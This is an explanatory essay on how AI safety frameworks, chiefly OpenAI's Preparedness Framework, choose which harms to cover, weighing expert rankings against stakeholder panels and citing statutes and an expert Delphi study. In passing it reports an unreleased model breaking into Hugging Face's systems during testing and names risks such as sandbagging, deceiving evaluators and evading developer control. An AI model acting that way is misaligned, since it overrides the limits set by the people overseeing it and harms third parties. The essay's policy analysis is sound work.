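# Stakeholder panels and expert rankings in choosing which AI harms a safety framework covers

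## What it means for a safety framework to cover a harm

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer or regulator names the harms an AI system might cause, sets the levels at which someone has to act, and specifies the safeguards that must then be in place. *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament (Rough, 2026), defines AI safety broadly as ways of reducing the potential risks from AI, and notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A framework's writers have to settle enough of that disagreement to list the harms it will cover. The two main ways to do this are to have specialists rank the risks by likelihood and severity, or to ask the people who would bear the harms (or a sample of the general public) which ones matter most to them.

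### What follows from a place on the list

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, covers three areas of capability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model (an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm) and sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

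Before a release that falls under the framework, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must have them even during development. OpenAI also commits to publishing test results and its reasons for major releases.

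This process has had at least one major test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework itself and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at each stage of a model's life: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release.

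A company may still work on a harm that its framework doesn't cover, but it hasn't committed to applying the framework's procedure to that harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion no longer has a threshold fixed in advance, a required report to the Safety Advisory Group, or a commitment to hold a model back. OpenAI also keeps an intermediate list of five Research Categories, including nuclear and radiological capabilities. It studies these threats and how to measure them but does not yet apply the full procedure.

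A framework can also list a harm but only partly cover it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, names four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets capability tiers for all of them except harmful manipulation. The company describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory because it thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Under the framework, staff also investigate incidents and report those that meet the legal criteria to the authorities. If coverage means required assessment and safeguards, harmful manipulation is perhaps half covered.

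### More risks than anyone can test for

A harm is damage to people or to things they value. A risk is a possible harm combined with its likelihood (how probable it is over some period) and its severity (how bad it would be, and for how many). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the ISO 31000 standard for risk management, which advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Suppose one accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and a malfunction is certain to kill ten people every year. Both come to ten expected deaths a year. They can be compared directly because both are measured in deaths. If the malfunction exposed medical records instead, someone would first have to decide how many exposed records are as bad as one death.

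The fullest catalogue of candidate harms is the MIT AI Risk Repository. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, retrieved 17,288 records, took suggestions from experts, and ended with 74 documents that classify AI risks, from which they extracted 1,725 entries. They sorted the entries by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from unfair discrimination to failures among interacting AI systems. They left about 13% of the entries out of the subdomains because these entries lacked detail or did not fit the definition of a risk (the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI).

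The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the catalogue grew from about 770 entries in its first version, in August 2024, to 1,725 by December 2025. The later total is not a count of distinct harms. Much of the growth is probably repetition, since different documents describe the same harm in different words. Some terms also cover more than one harm. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens.

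Even the broadest document in the collection touches on only 20 of the 24 groups, and the average document touches on eight. Each addition to a framework like OpenAI's needs its own threat model, tests, thresholds and safeguards. Saeri and colleagues cite guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that organisations must prioritise because resources are finite and risks differ in severity.

The Repository cannot be used for the triage, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or how severe each risk is. It does show how often a subject comes up, but that measures how much attention writers have paid to it. Risks from many AI systems interacting appear in only 7% of the documents, and the researchers think the subject may deserve more attention as systems grow more autonomous. The Repository covers English-language articles, preprints and reports that classify risks across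 several sectors, so it omits any harm that users have complained about but nobody has put into a general classification.

### Four decisions, and one harm followed through them

Choosing which risks a safety framework covers involves at least four decisions: which harms to consider, which to include, how to rank them, and what level of risk to accept. Making one of these decisions doesn't settle the others. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, where a user relies on it for company until the rest of their life suffers, is a useful example because it is treated differently at each step.

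People have certainly considered emotional dependence, which the Repository places in a subdomain called "overreliance and unsafe use". In an earlier edition, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 documents and found that subdomain in 32% of them. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63%, and cyberattacks and weapons in 57%.

Emotional dependence is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it studies the "relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being, but it does so outside that framework, whose entry criteria require the potential for severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a far lower bar, counting risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion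 in losses from a single incident. Dependence still fits poorly, since it builds up one user at a time. It also fits poorly under harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples, because a chatbot can foster dependence without anybody running a campaign.

Part of the difficulty is where the harm arises. Rough contrasts technical approaches, which often evaluate a system in research settings before release, with sociotechnical ones, which examine it in the society where people use it. Researchers can test in advance whether a model can help write malware, but dependence may take months of ordinary use to appear, and it involves the user's circumstances as much as the model.

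A framework can choose which harms to cover without ranking them. Under OpenAI's criteria, each capability passes or fails regardless of how it compares with others. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts did compare risks, and they placed overreliance and unsafe use twentieth by severity but eighth among the risks that most concerned them. Those ranks don't apply to emotional dependence alone, because the same subdomain includes people who trust a chatbot in a medical emergency. The people who group the risks therefore influence the ranking before the experts vote.

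Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks sets a threshold for how much emotional dependence is acceptable. If a chatbot with 100 million users caused one in 10,000 of them to withdraw from friends and family (the figures are invented), 10,000 people would be affected. A psychiatrist could help check that rate and describe what withdrawal does to someone. But whether 10,000 cases are too many, given the comfort other users get from the same product, is a judgment about what a society should tolerate, and a better estimate of the rate would not settle it.

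In practice, deciding which harms to include overlaps with deciding how much each one matters. A severity threshold of thousands of deaths determines which harms are included, but it also reflects a judgment that smaller harms don't need the framework's strongest protections. Harms below the threshold are never ranked, so if a company then invites the public to rank the rest, it has already made much of the judgment about which harms matter most.

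### Whom to ask

At least six kinds of people could take part in these decisions, and they know different things.

- Technical specialists build, test or attack models. On emotional dependence, they could say whether a model tends to flatter users or discourage them from ending a conversation, and whether a change in training would stop it.
- Specialists in a field of harm know the damage better than the machine: virologists, psychiatrists, fraud investigators. OpenAI provides for advice from such people and notes that they may not be experts in AI.
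- Forecasters put probabilities on future events. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. Forecasting works best on questions with a date and a checkable answer, so a death toll suits it better than loneliness does.
- A representative sample of the public matches the population in such things as age, sex and region. It can show what people at large would tolerate, although most of its members may never have met the harm in question.
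- People already harmed can describe how the trouble began and what might have stopped it. Their own case cannot tell them how common it is.
- Organised stakeholders are companies, campaign groups and associations that speak for an interest. Many employ specialists of their own, so a consultation full of them is no substitute for a panel of ordinary people.

Experts and stakeholders overlap more than the usual contrast between them suggests. An affected stakeholder is anyone a system may harm, whether or not they use it. (Saeri and colleagues count direct users as a separate group, and put employees subject to AI decisions among the affected.) A nurse whose hospital brings in a medical chatbot is a specialist in a field of harm when she judges whether its advice about a child's fever is safe. She is also an affected stakeholder if the hospital starts to follow the chatbot's assessments over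 hers or blames her for its mistakes. She may take part in a consultation for her union, and she may know nothing about how the model works. Whether someone is an expert therefore depends on the question, and readers can learn little from a report that "experts" ranked some risks unless they know what those people were experts in.

### Where the two positions part

One disagreement is about who notices harms. Supporters of panels argue that the people who live with a system encounter its harms first, often before researchers have named them. That is plausible for dependence on a chatbot, but much less so for an engineered pandemic, which nobody can report from experience. OpenAI makes a related point when it says that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. This disagreement matters most for the first decision, because a harm that nobody has noticed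 cannot be considered in the other three.

Specialists have their strongest claim in estimating harms. Whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen depends on laboratory facts that a lay panel does not know. Specialists have a weaker claim when harms depend on daily life, because a teacher or carer may know more than an engineer about how often things go wrong.

The two sides differ most sharply over how to weigh different harms against each other, for example, how many people's loss of privacy is as bad as one death. Training in machine learning or virology does not answer such questions. Supporters of panels conclude that the people who would bear the harms should have a say in the weights. Supporters of expert ranking can reply that somebody has to apply one set of weights consistently across two dozen risks, and that an explicit severity scale at least lets outsiders see what those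 weights are.

A longer list of harms requires more testing and monitoring, which take staff and computing power away from other work. OpenAI defends its high bar for inclusion as a way to make sure that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. A short list also has drawbacks, but they fall on people other than the developer. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

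## The case for expert selection, and how developers apply it

Supporters of expert selection argue that specialists should choose which harms a framework covers. They point out that some of the gravest harms from AI have not happened, so there are no victims to consult about them. Judging whether such a harm could happen takes technical knowledge, some of which governments keep secret. A framework also has no effect unless staff can measure how close a model has come to enabling the harm and say at what point they will act, and both tasks require specialists.

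The premises are mostly true, but choosing a list also means deciding how bad a harm has to be before it counts, and none of the premises covers that decision.

### Harms with no victims yet

Nobody is known to have died in a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, so a framework built only from people's own reports of harm would leave out such pandemics. OpenAI's staff had to work from imagined scenarios. The first version of the company's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023), tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research on its own). OpenAI described these as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It conceded that the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep searching for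 "unknown unknowns".

One objection is that specialists haven't lived through an AI-assisted pandemic either. A harm that has had no victims can also still have stakeholders, since anyone who can catch a disease has an interest in whether a company's product makes an outbreak more likely. The premise that there are no victims to consult is also getting weaker for some harms, including cyberattacks. Constantin reported that during testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

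Supporters of expert selection can reply that specialists have evidence about parts of an event even if the whole event has never occurred. They know how earlier pathogens spread and which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and they can test whether a model helps with those steps. Specialists therefore seem better qualified to judge whether a harm is possible and roughly how it would unfold. But the people at risk have as much right as anyone to say how much they would give up to prevent it.

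### Knowledge that outsiders lack

OpenAI bases its biological tests on five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists wrote the tests, which include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. A lay panel could quickly learn the stages, but it could not tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Nuclear weapons are even harder to assess because, according to OpenAI, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, so even most specialists cannot see the evidence.

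Companies with expert staff have still made serious misjudgments. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. The specialists who make these judgments also usually work for the developer. Former employees told a House of Commons committee that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

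Supporters of expert selection can reply that the answer is better or more independent specialists, because a lay panel probably wouldn't have predicted the break-in. That reply addresses the charge of incompetence, but it helps less if a developer wants to keep the choice for itself, because the developer would have to concede that its own staff shouldn't have the final say. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because if officials or company staff choose a harm using evidence that nobody else may see, outsiders can't check whether they chose well. A government institute with the right clearances could check on the public's behalf, but it would need access to the models.

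### Harms that fit a threshold

A framework commits a company to act when a model reaches a certain threshold, so someone must be able to tell when that happens. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. Without an evaluation, the Safety Advisory Group would have no result to compare with the threshold, and a promise to act at "High" capability would mean little.

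A company may end up guarding against the harms it knows how to test for, which may not be the worst ones. A multiple-choice test on virology takes an afternoon to run, while a test for gradual damage to public debate might take years and still leave people arguing about the cause.

OpenAI responds to this in two ways. It studies some hard-to-measure threats as research categories, and it handles other harms outside the framework, through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave) and its investigations of misuse. The strength of the second response depends on how binding those other channels are. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, but said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.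 The Model Spec gives a user worried about manipulation a statement of the company's aims, which offers some protection, but less than a threshold that can stop a release.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Since April 2025, OpenAI has treated a capability as a tracked category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. Some of the criteria are factual, while others depend on what the company values or finds practical.

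A risk is "plausible" if someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to a severe harm. This is mainly a factual question, and the bar is fairly low because the pathway only has to be possible. OpenAI does not ask for a probability here, so the criterion does not distinguish a one-in-ten risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

A harm is "measurable" if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for it. Whether good evaluations exist is a matter of fact, but requiring them before the framework covers a harm is a matter of convenience, since the lack of a test does not make a harm less dangerous. The requirement is still reasonable, because thresholds depend on measurement.

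For OpenAI to count a risk as "severe", there must be a plausible threat model in which it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Of the criteria, this one most clearly reflects a value judgment. Specialists can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but their expertise can't establish that the threshold should be thousands rather than fifty, or that the definition should include deaths and economic damage but not lost freedoms.

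The fourth criterion, "net new", compares the outcome with what people could already achieve without frontier AI, using the tools and resources of a time such as 2021. The comparison takes into account scale, cost and who the attacker is. A state laboratory could make a biological weapon long before chatbots existed, but if a model lets a novice make one, the risk is new. The comparison is factual once somebody has picked the baseline, but picking it is partly a moral choice, because a company that excludes old harms takes responsibility only for the danger it adds and leaves existing dangers to others.

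Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that either people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to undo it. Presumably this is because a company can correct a slow, reversible harm after release but has to prevent a sudden or permanent one in advance. Whether a remedy exists is a question of fact, but the criterion also relies on an unstated value judgment that it's acceptable for some people to suffer while the company finds and applies the remedy.

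A capability that fails one of the five criteria can still become a research category if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. The research categories are currently long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. Some are included because OpenAI thinks it needs better threat models before it can measure them rigorously. Others would cause no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards on a tracked category. Research categories don't get the full procedure of tests, thresholds and safeguards, but OpenAI commits to sharing summaries of its findings publicly where feasible.

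Research categories can affect safeguards too, which makes the distinction between them and tracked categories less sharp. For example, OpenAI's response to long-range autonomy, a research category, is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment (the model itself causing the harm) if a model reaches High in any tracked category.

### Three harms put through the criteria

OpenAI has published its decisions but no scores for each criterion, so readers have to infer the reasons for some decisions from its wording. The table shows one interpretation.

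| Criterion | Help with biological weapons | Persuasion | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes for political harm, doubtful for mass death | Yes for individuals, less clear for thousands |
| Measurable | Yes, through expert-written tests and laboratory studies | Partly: tests can measure changed opinions | Poorly before release |
| Severe | Yes: possibly millions of deaths | Not if the damage is to an election | Only if separate cases count together |
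| Net new | Yes, for novices | Yes, if cost and scale count | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: few safeguards exist | Arguable | Mostly no |
| OpenAI's decision | Tracked | Tracked in 2023, removed in 2025 | Not a category in either version |

Biological weapons meet every selection criterion. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. The harm qualifies because society would have few ways to stop an outbreak, even though an outbreak takes weeks to spread and so isn't strictly instantaneous.

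Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons are severe, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to the research list in 2025. Its reasons were partly factual, since a bomb-maker needs fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of expertise. It also said that legal controls on information prevent a full study outside a classified context. Biological weapons are therefore treated differently partly because a novice could more easily put the knowledge into practice and partly because a company can more easily test for the risk. The second reason is about convenience, although OpenAI says it will consult the US government on how to assess the nuclear risk.

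Persuasion was on the list in 2023, and OpenAI described four levels of it.

- At low, a model's content persuades about as well as a low-quality article.
- At medium, it matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- At high, it has the effect of a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections.
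- At critical, it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored high after safeguards. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

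Sixteen months later OpenAI removed the category, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed systemic or societal solutions. It didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. Measurement can't have been the whole problem, since researchers can compare a model's arguments with human ones and see which change more readers' minds, much as the 2023 levels imply. The "net new" criterion doesn't exclude persuasion either, because producing expert persuasion at almost no cost is the kind of change in scale and price that it allows for.

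OpenAI probably excluded election manipulation on grounds of severity. Its explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, under which a manipulated election counts only if it leads to mass casualties or enormous economic losses. Many people would say that being deprived of a fair election is itself a grave harm. That view is not a technical mistake, and specialists in machine learning have no special standing to correct it. A company might also reasonably reserve its most demanding procedure for mass death and leave elections to electoral law. Choosing between these views is a political judgment, and OpenAI made it for everyone who uses its products.

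OpenAI kept parts of the old persuasion category under other names. In 2023 it placed tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. In the 2025 version, it moved social engineering to long-range autonomy and deception to undermining safeguards. OpenAI therefore still studies persuasion as a way for a model to carry out an attack or escape control, but the framework no longer covers persuasion as a harm to the people persuaded and to their politics.

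OpenAI kept AI self-improvement on its tracked list, which suggests that it applies the criteria with some flexibility. Faster AI research doesn't itself harm anyone, but OpenAI argues that a rapid acceleration could produce new risks faster than the company could detect or contain them, with consequences it calls hard to predict. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineering assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. It reaches one version of the Critical threshold if it cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth, for several months. These thresholds are more or less measurable, but the pathway from them to thousands of deaths is no more specific than the one from mass manipulation to political violence. There may be good reasons to fear self-improvement more than mass manipulation, but the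 five criteria don't provide them.

Whether emotional dependence also fails on severity depends on how one counts the harm. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and dependence on it contributes to a suicide or a serious breakdown in one user out of every 100,000 (both figures are invented). That would be 5,000 people, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require them to be harmed in a single incident. Someone would still have to show with evidence that the chatbot was the cause.

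The fifth criterion is harder for dependence to meet, because dependence develops gradually and a developer that notices it can usually change the model. The harm is therefore neither instantaneous nor irremediable. This is a sensible reason to monitor for dependence after release, but the reasoning depends on the developer looking for the problem and acting on what it finds. It also gives little weight to people who suffer lasting injury before then (a suicide is as irremediable as a pandemic death). Dependence is difficult to test for before release, too. Both value judgments and convenience thus keep it off the list, even if the harm turns out to be worse than OpenAI expects.

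### Who applies the criteria at OpenAI

OpenAI draws on its own research and, where it thinks appropriate, on feedback from academic researchers, independent specialists, the US government and its partners, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. It also considers legal and policy mandates. These sources do not include users or the general public. The 2023 version of the framework mentioned "democratic inputs to AI" as part of the company's safety work outside the framework, alongside reducing bias and factual errors.

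Changes to the framework, like release decisions, go from the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leadership. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside specialists can give opinions on the evidence if the group asks. Under this arrangement, managers select the harms with expert advice. The argument for expertise does not specifically support this arrangement, and someone who accepted all its premises could prefer an independent scientific body.

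Developers also need staff to look for harms that aren't yet on the list. In 2023 OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of research, monitoring and forecasting under the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In practice the list has lagged behind events. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. When it announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, it still linked to the April 2025 version, with a rewrite under way. Constantin attributes the rewrite to two events, the discovery that Astra might be at the Critical level and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of standards, according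 to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Both events concern a harm that the company already tracked. It's less clear what kind of event would push a company to add a harm that it doesn't track, since its tests would not be designed to detect it.

### Other developers' lists

Developers read one another's frameworks. OpenAI says it drew its five criteria partly from Meta's framework, and notes that its two main reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies did not reach their lists independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

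Anthropic's May 2025 policy (since replaced) set thresholds for two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research. Anthropic continued to study cyber operations but set no formal threshold for them. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and the board approved changes to the policy. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and took an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company's governance bodies made the decisions. Both companies provided for outside expertise, but neither gave a lay panel a role in choosing which harms to cover.

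The most telling difference is over manipulation, which Google DeepMind added to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The two categories aren't identical, since Google DeepMind concentrated on systematic changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. But two companies with similar expertise and access to much the same research still disagreed about whether a framework should cover this kind of harm. Developers also differed on cyber operations, for which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had formal thresholds when Anthropic did not. These differences suggest that technical knowledge doesn't settle which harms a framework covers.

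### Lists fixed by statute

A legislature can make the choice for developers by defining the harms in law. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

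California's definition, like OpenAI's criteria, sets a minimum level of harm, but its numbers are much lower. It uses fifty casualties where OpenAI uses "thousands", and $1 billion where OpenAI uses "hundreds of billions". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adopts the lower figures. The gap comes from the thresholds' different purposes, not from a new laboratory result. California's legislators set theirs where they thought the law should start to apply, while OpenAI set its own to reserve its strictest procedure for the worst cases.

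New York's RAISE Act works similarly. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by an AI model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

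A legal definition like California's gives the list of harms a democratic origin and makes it hard for a company to drop one that has become inconvenient, but the list is also hard for anyone else to change. Emotional dependence falls outside that definition because it does not happen in a single incident and is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition lists. A developer may add it voluntarily, but if researchers found next year that it was killing thousands of people, the definition would not cover it until the legislature changed the law.

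### Ministers as the people who set the limits

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a different division of labour in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. Developers had told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law, the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The first of the ten weaknesses the committee listed was the lack of definitions of unacceptable harms and of risk thresholds.

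The committee said that ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced models, would supply technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to demand independent checks, pause high-risk training and block releases. The committee also said that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them.

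OpenAI's rules for responding to competitors illustrate the problem the committee had in mind. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but the company itself decides whether it has met them, and the people exposed to the extra risk have no say.

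Under the committee's scheme, specialists test models and estimate what the models could do, which is where the argument for using specialists is strongest, and ministers, whom voters can remove, choose the limits. The scheme's weakness is that voters judge ministers on everything they do, so an election result is very weak evidence of how many privacy breaches voters consider as bad as one death. Ministers would also depend on the institute's specialists to tell them which harms to consider.

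Two months earlier, another parliamentary committee had gone somewhat further towards asking the public directly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for heavier legal duties on riskier systems and warned that the harms were particularly acute for already minoritised communities. The committee also wanted Parliament to ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques, with a public consultation on the details of the prohibitions, as reported in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Subliminal influence is close to the harm OpenAI removed from its list in 2025.

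## How experts rank AI risks: the 2026 Delphi study

OpenAI's criteria and the American statutes determine which harms count but don't rank them. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland tried to rank 24 kinds of AI risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm each would do by 2030. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about the danger from AI as a whole, and few had compared one AI risk with another.

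The specialists also explained their scores in writing. Their comments matter almost as much as the scores, because specialists who gave similar scores sometimes had quite different harms in mind.

### Who counted as an expert

Participants needed either two years' experience in a relevant job (at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, for example) or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk, and most had both. The researchers emailed people from a database they had built and asked participants to suggest colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. The other participants nominated themselves through a public form or heard about the study through professional networks.

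According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. The largest group, about 45% of participants, came from universities. Nine participants worked for companies that build the most advanced models. Among those who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe and two people were from Africa.

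Participants decided for themselves which risks they knew about, and for most questions they rated only those. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, at 34, and lack of transparency had the most, at 163. The rater counts for all 24 risks add up to 2,296, so the average participant claimed relevant knowledge of between eight and nine risks. Very few people specialize in eight fields, so "expert" here means something like a professional who works on AI risk and follows the subject broadly. For example, 84 people rated the category that includes biological weapons, but Saeri and colleagues do not report how many of them had worked with pathogens.

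### Three rounds of answers

A Delphi study keeps participants anonymous and asks them the same questions several times. This is meant to stop them from deferring to whoever is most senior or speaks first, as people tend to do in an ordinary committee. Between rounds, participants see how the whole group answered and why, and they can change their own answers. Some disagreements disappear because one person had misread a definition, and those that remain suggest that people really do see the matter differently.

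The first round took place in September 2025. In October and again in November, the researchers sent out charts of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. They pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save time. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

Some participants changed their minds. One first rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to failures among interacting AI systems, then changed the rating to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. Another kept the minority view that regulators were only minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that judges are likewise not responsible for crime.

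People may move towards the group's view because they learned something or because they dislike being the odd one out, even anonymously. Saeri and colleagues applied a strict test of agreement to the questions about vulnerability and responsibility: at least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and more than half had to match it exactly. (The second threshold is more than 50% in the supplement but more than 60% in the methods section.) They set no such test for severity. The severity order is an average of opinions, and they report that participants differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were.

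### From 100 points to a rank

For each risk, the survey asked how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. Each expert divided 100 points among the levels. In terms of deaths and injuries, the levels were:

- negligible: minor injuries at most
- minor: more serious injuries, but no deaths
- substantial: 1 to 99 casualties
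- severe: mass casualties, up to a million deaths
- catastrophic: more than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence

As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and take a weighted average. If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the probabilities of the five levels, then

$$\text{mean severity} = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

Suppose an expert divides 100 points among five severity levels, scored from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The expert gives one risk 0, 0, 60, 30 and 10 points, and a second risk 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Both have a mean severity of 3.5, although the second is three times as likely to end in catastrophe (30% against 10%). MIT FutureTech also charts the probability of harm that is at least substantial (level 3 or higher), and the first risk looks worse on that measure, at 100% against 75%.

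The tie arises because the average counts every step up the scale equally. The step from level 2 to level 3 may add one death, while the step from 4 to 5 may add millions. If a severe outcome killed 100,000 people and a catastrophic one killed 10 million (both figures are invented), the first risk would carry about 1 million expected deaths and the second about 3 million. Ranking by likelihood-weighted impact, as the ISO standard advises, would put the second risk well ahead.

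The same thing happens in the real results. Dangerous capabilities, a category for AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, has a mean severity of 3.49 on the five-point scale, only slightly above false information at 3.44. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and false information 12.8%. The means are close because the points outside the catastrophic level average slightly higher for false information (about 3.2) than for dangerous capabilities (about 3.1).

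Misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) isn't in the top five by mean severity, but the experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, higher than that of false information. A developer whose framework is meant to prevent catastrophes would probably list misalignment first, while a consumer regulator might prefer to rank by mean severity. The experts' answers can support either list, so whoever picks the summary measure has some influence over the ranking.

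### What the experts concluded

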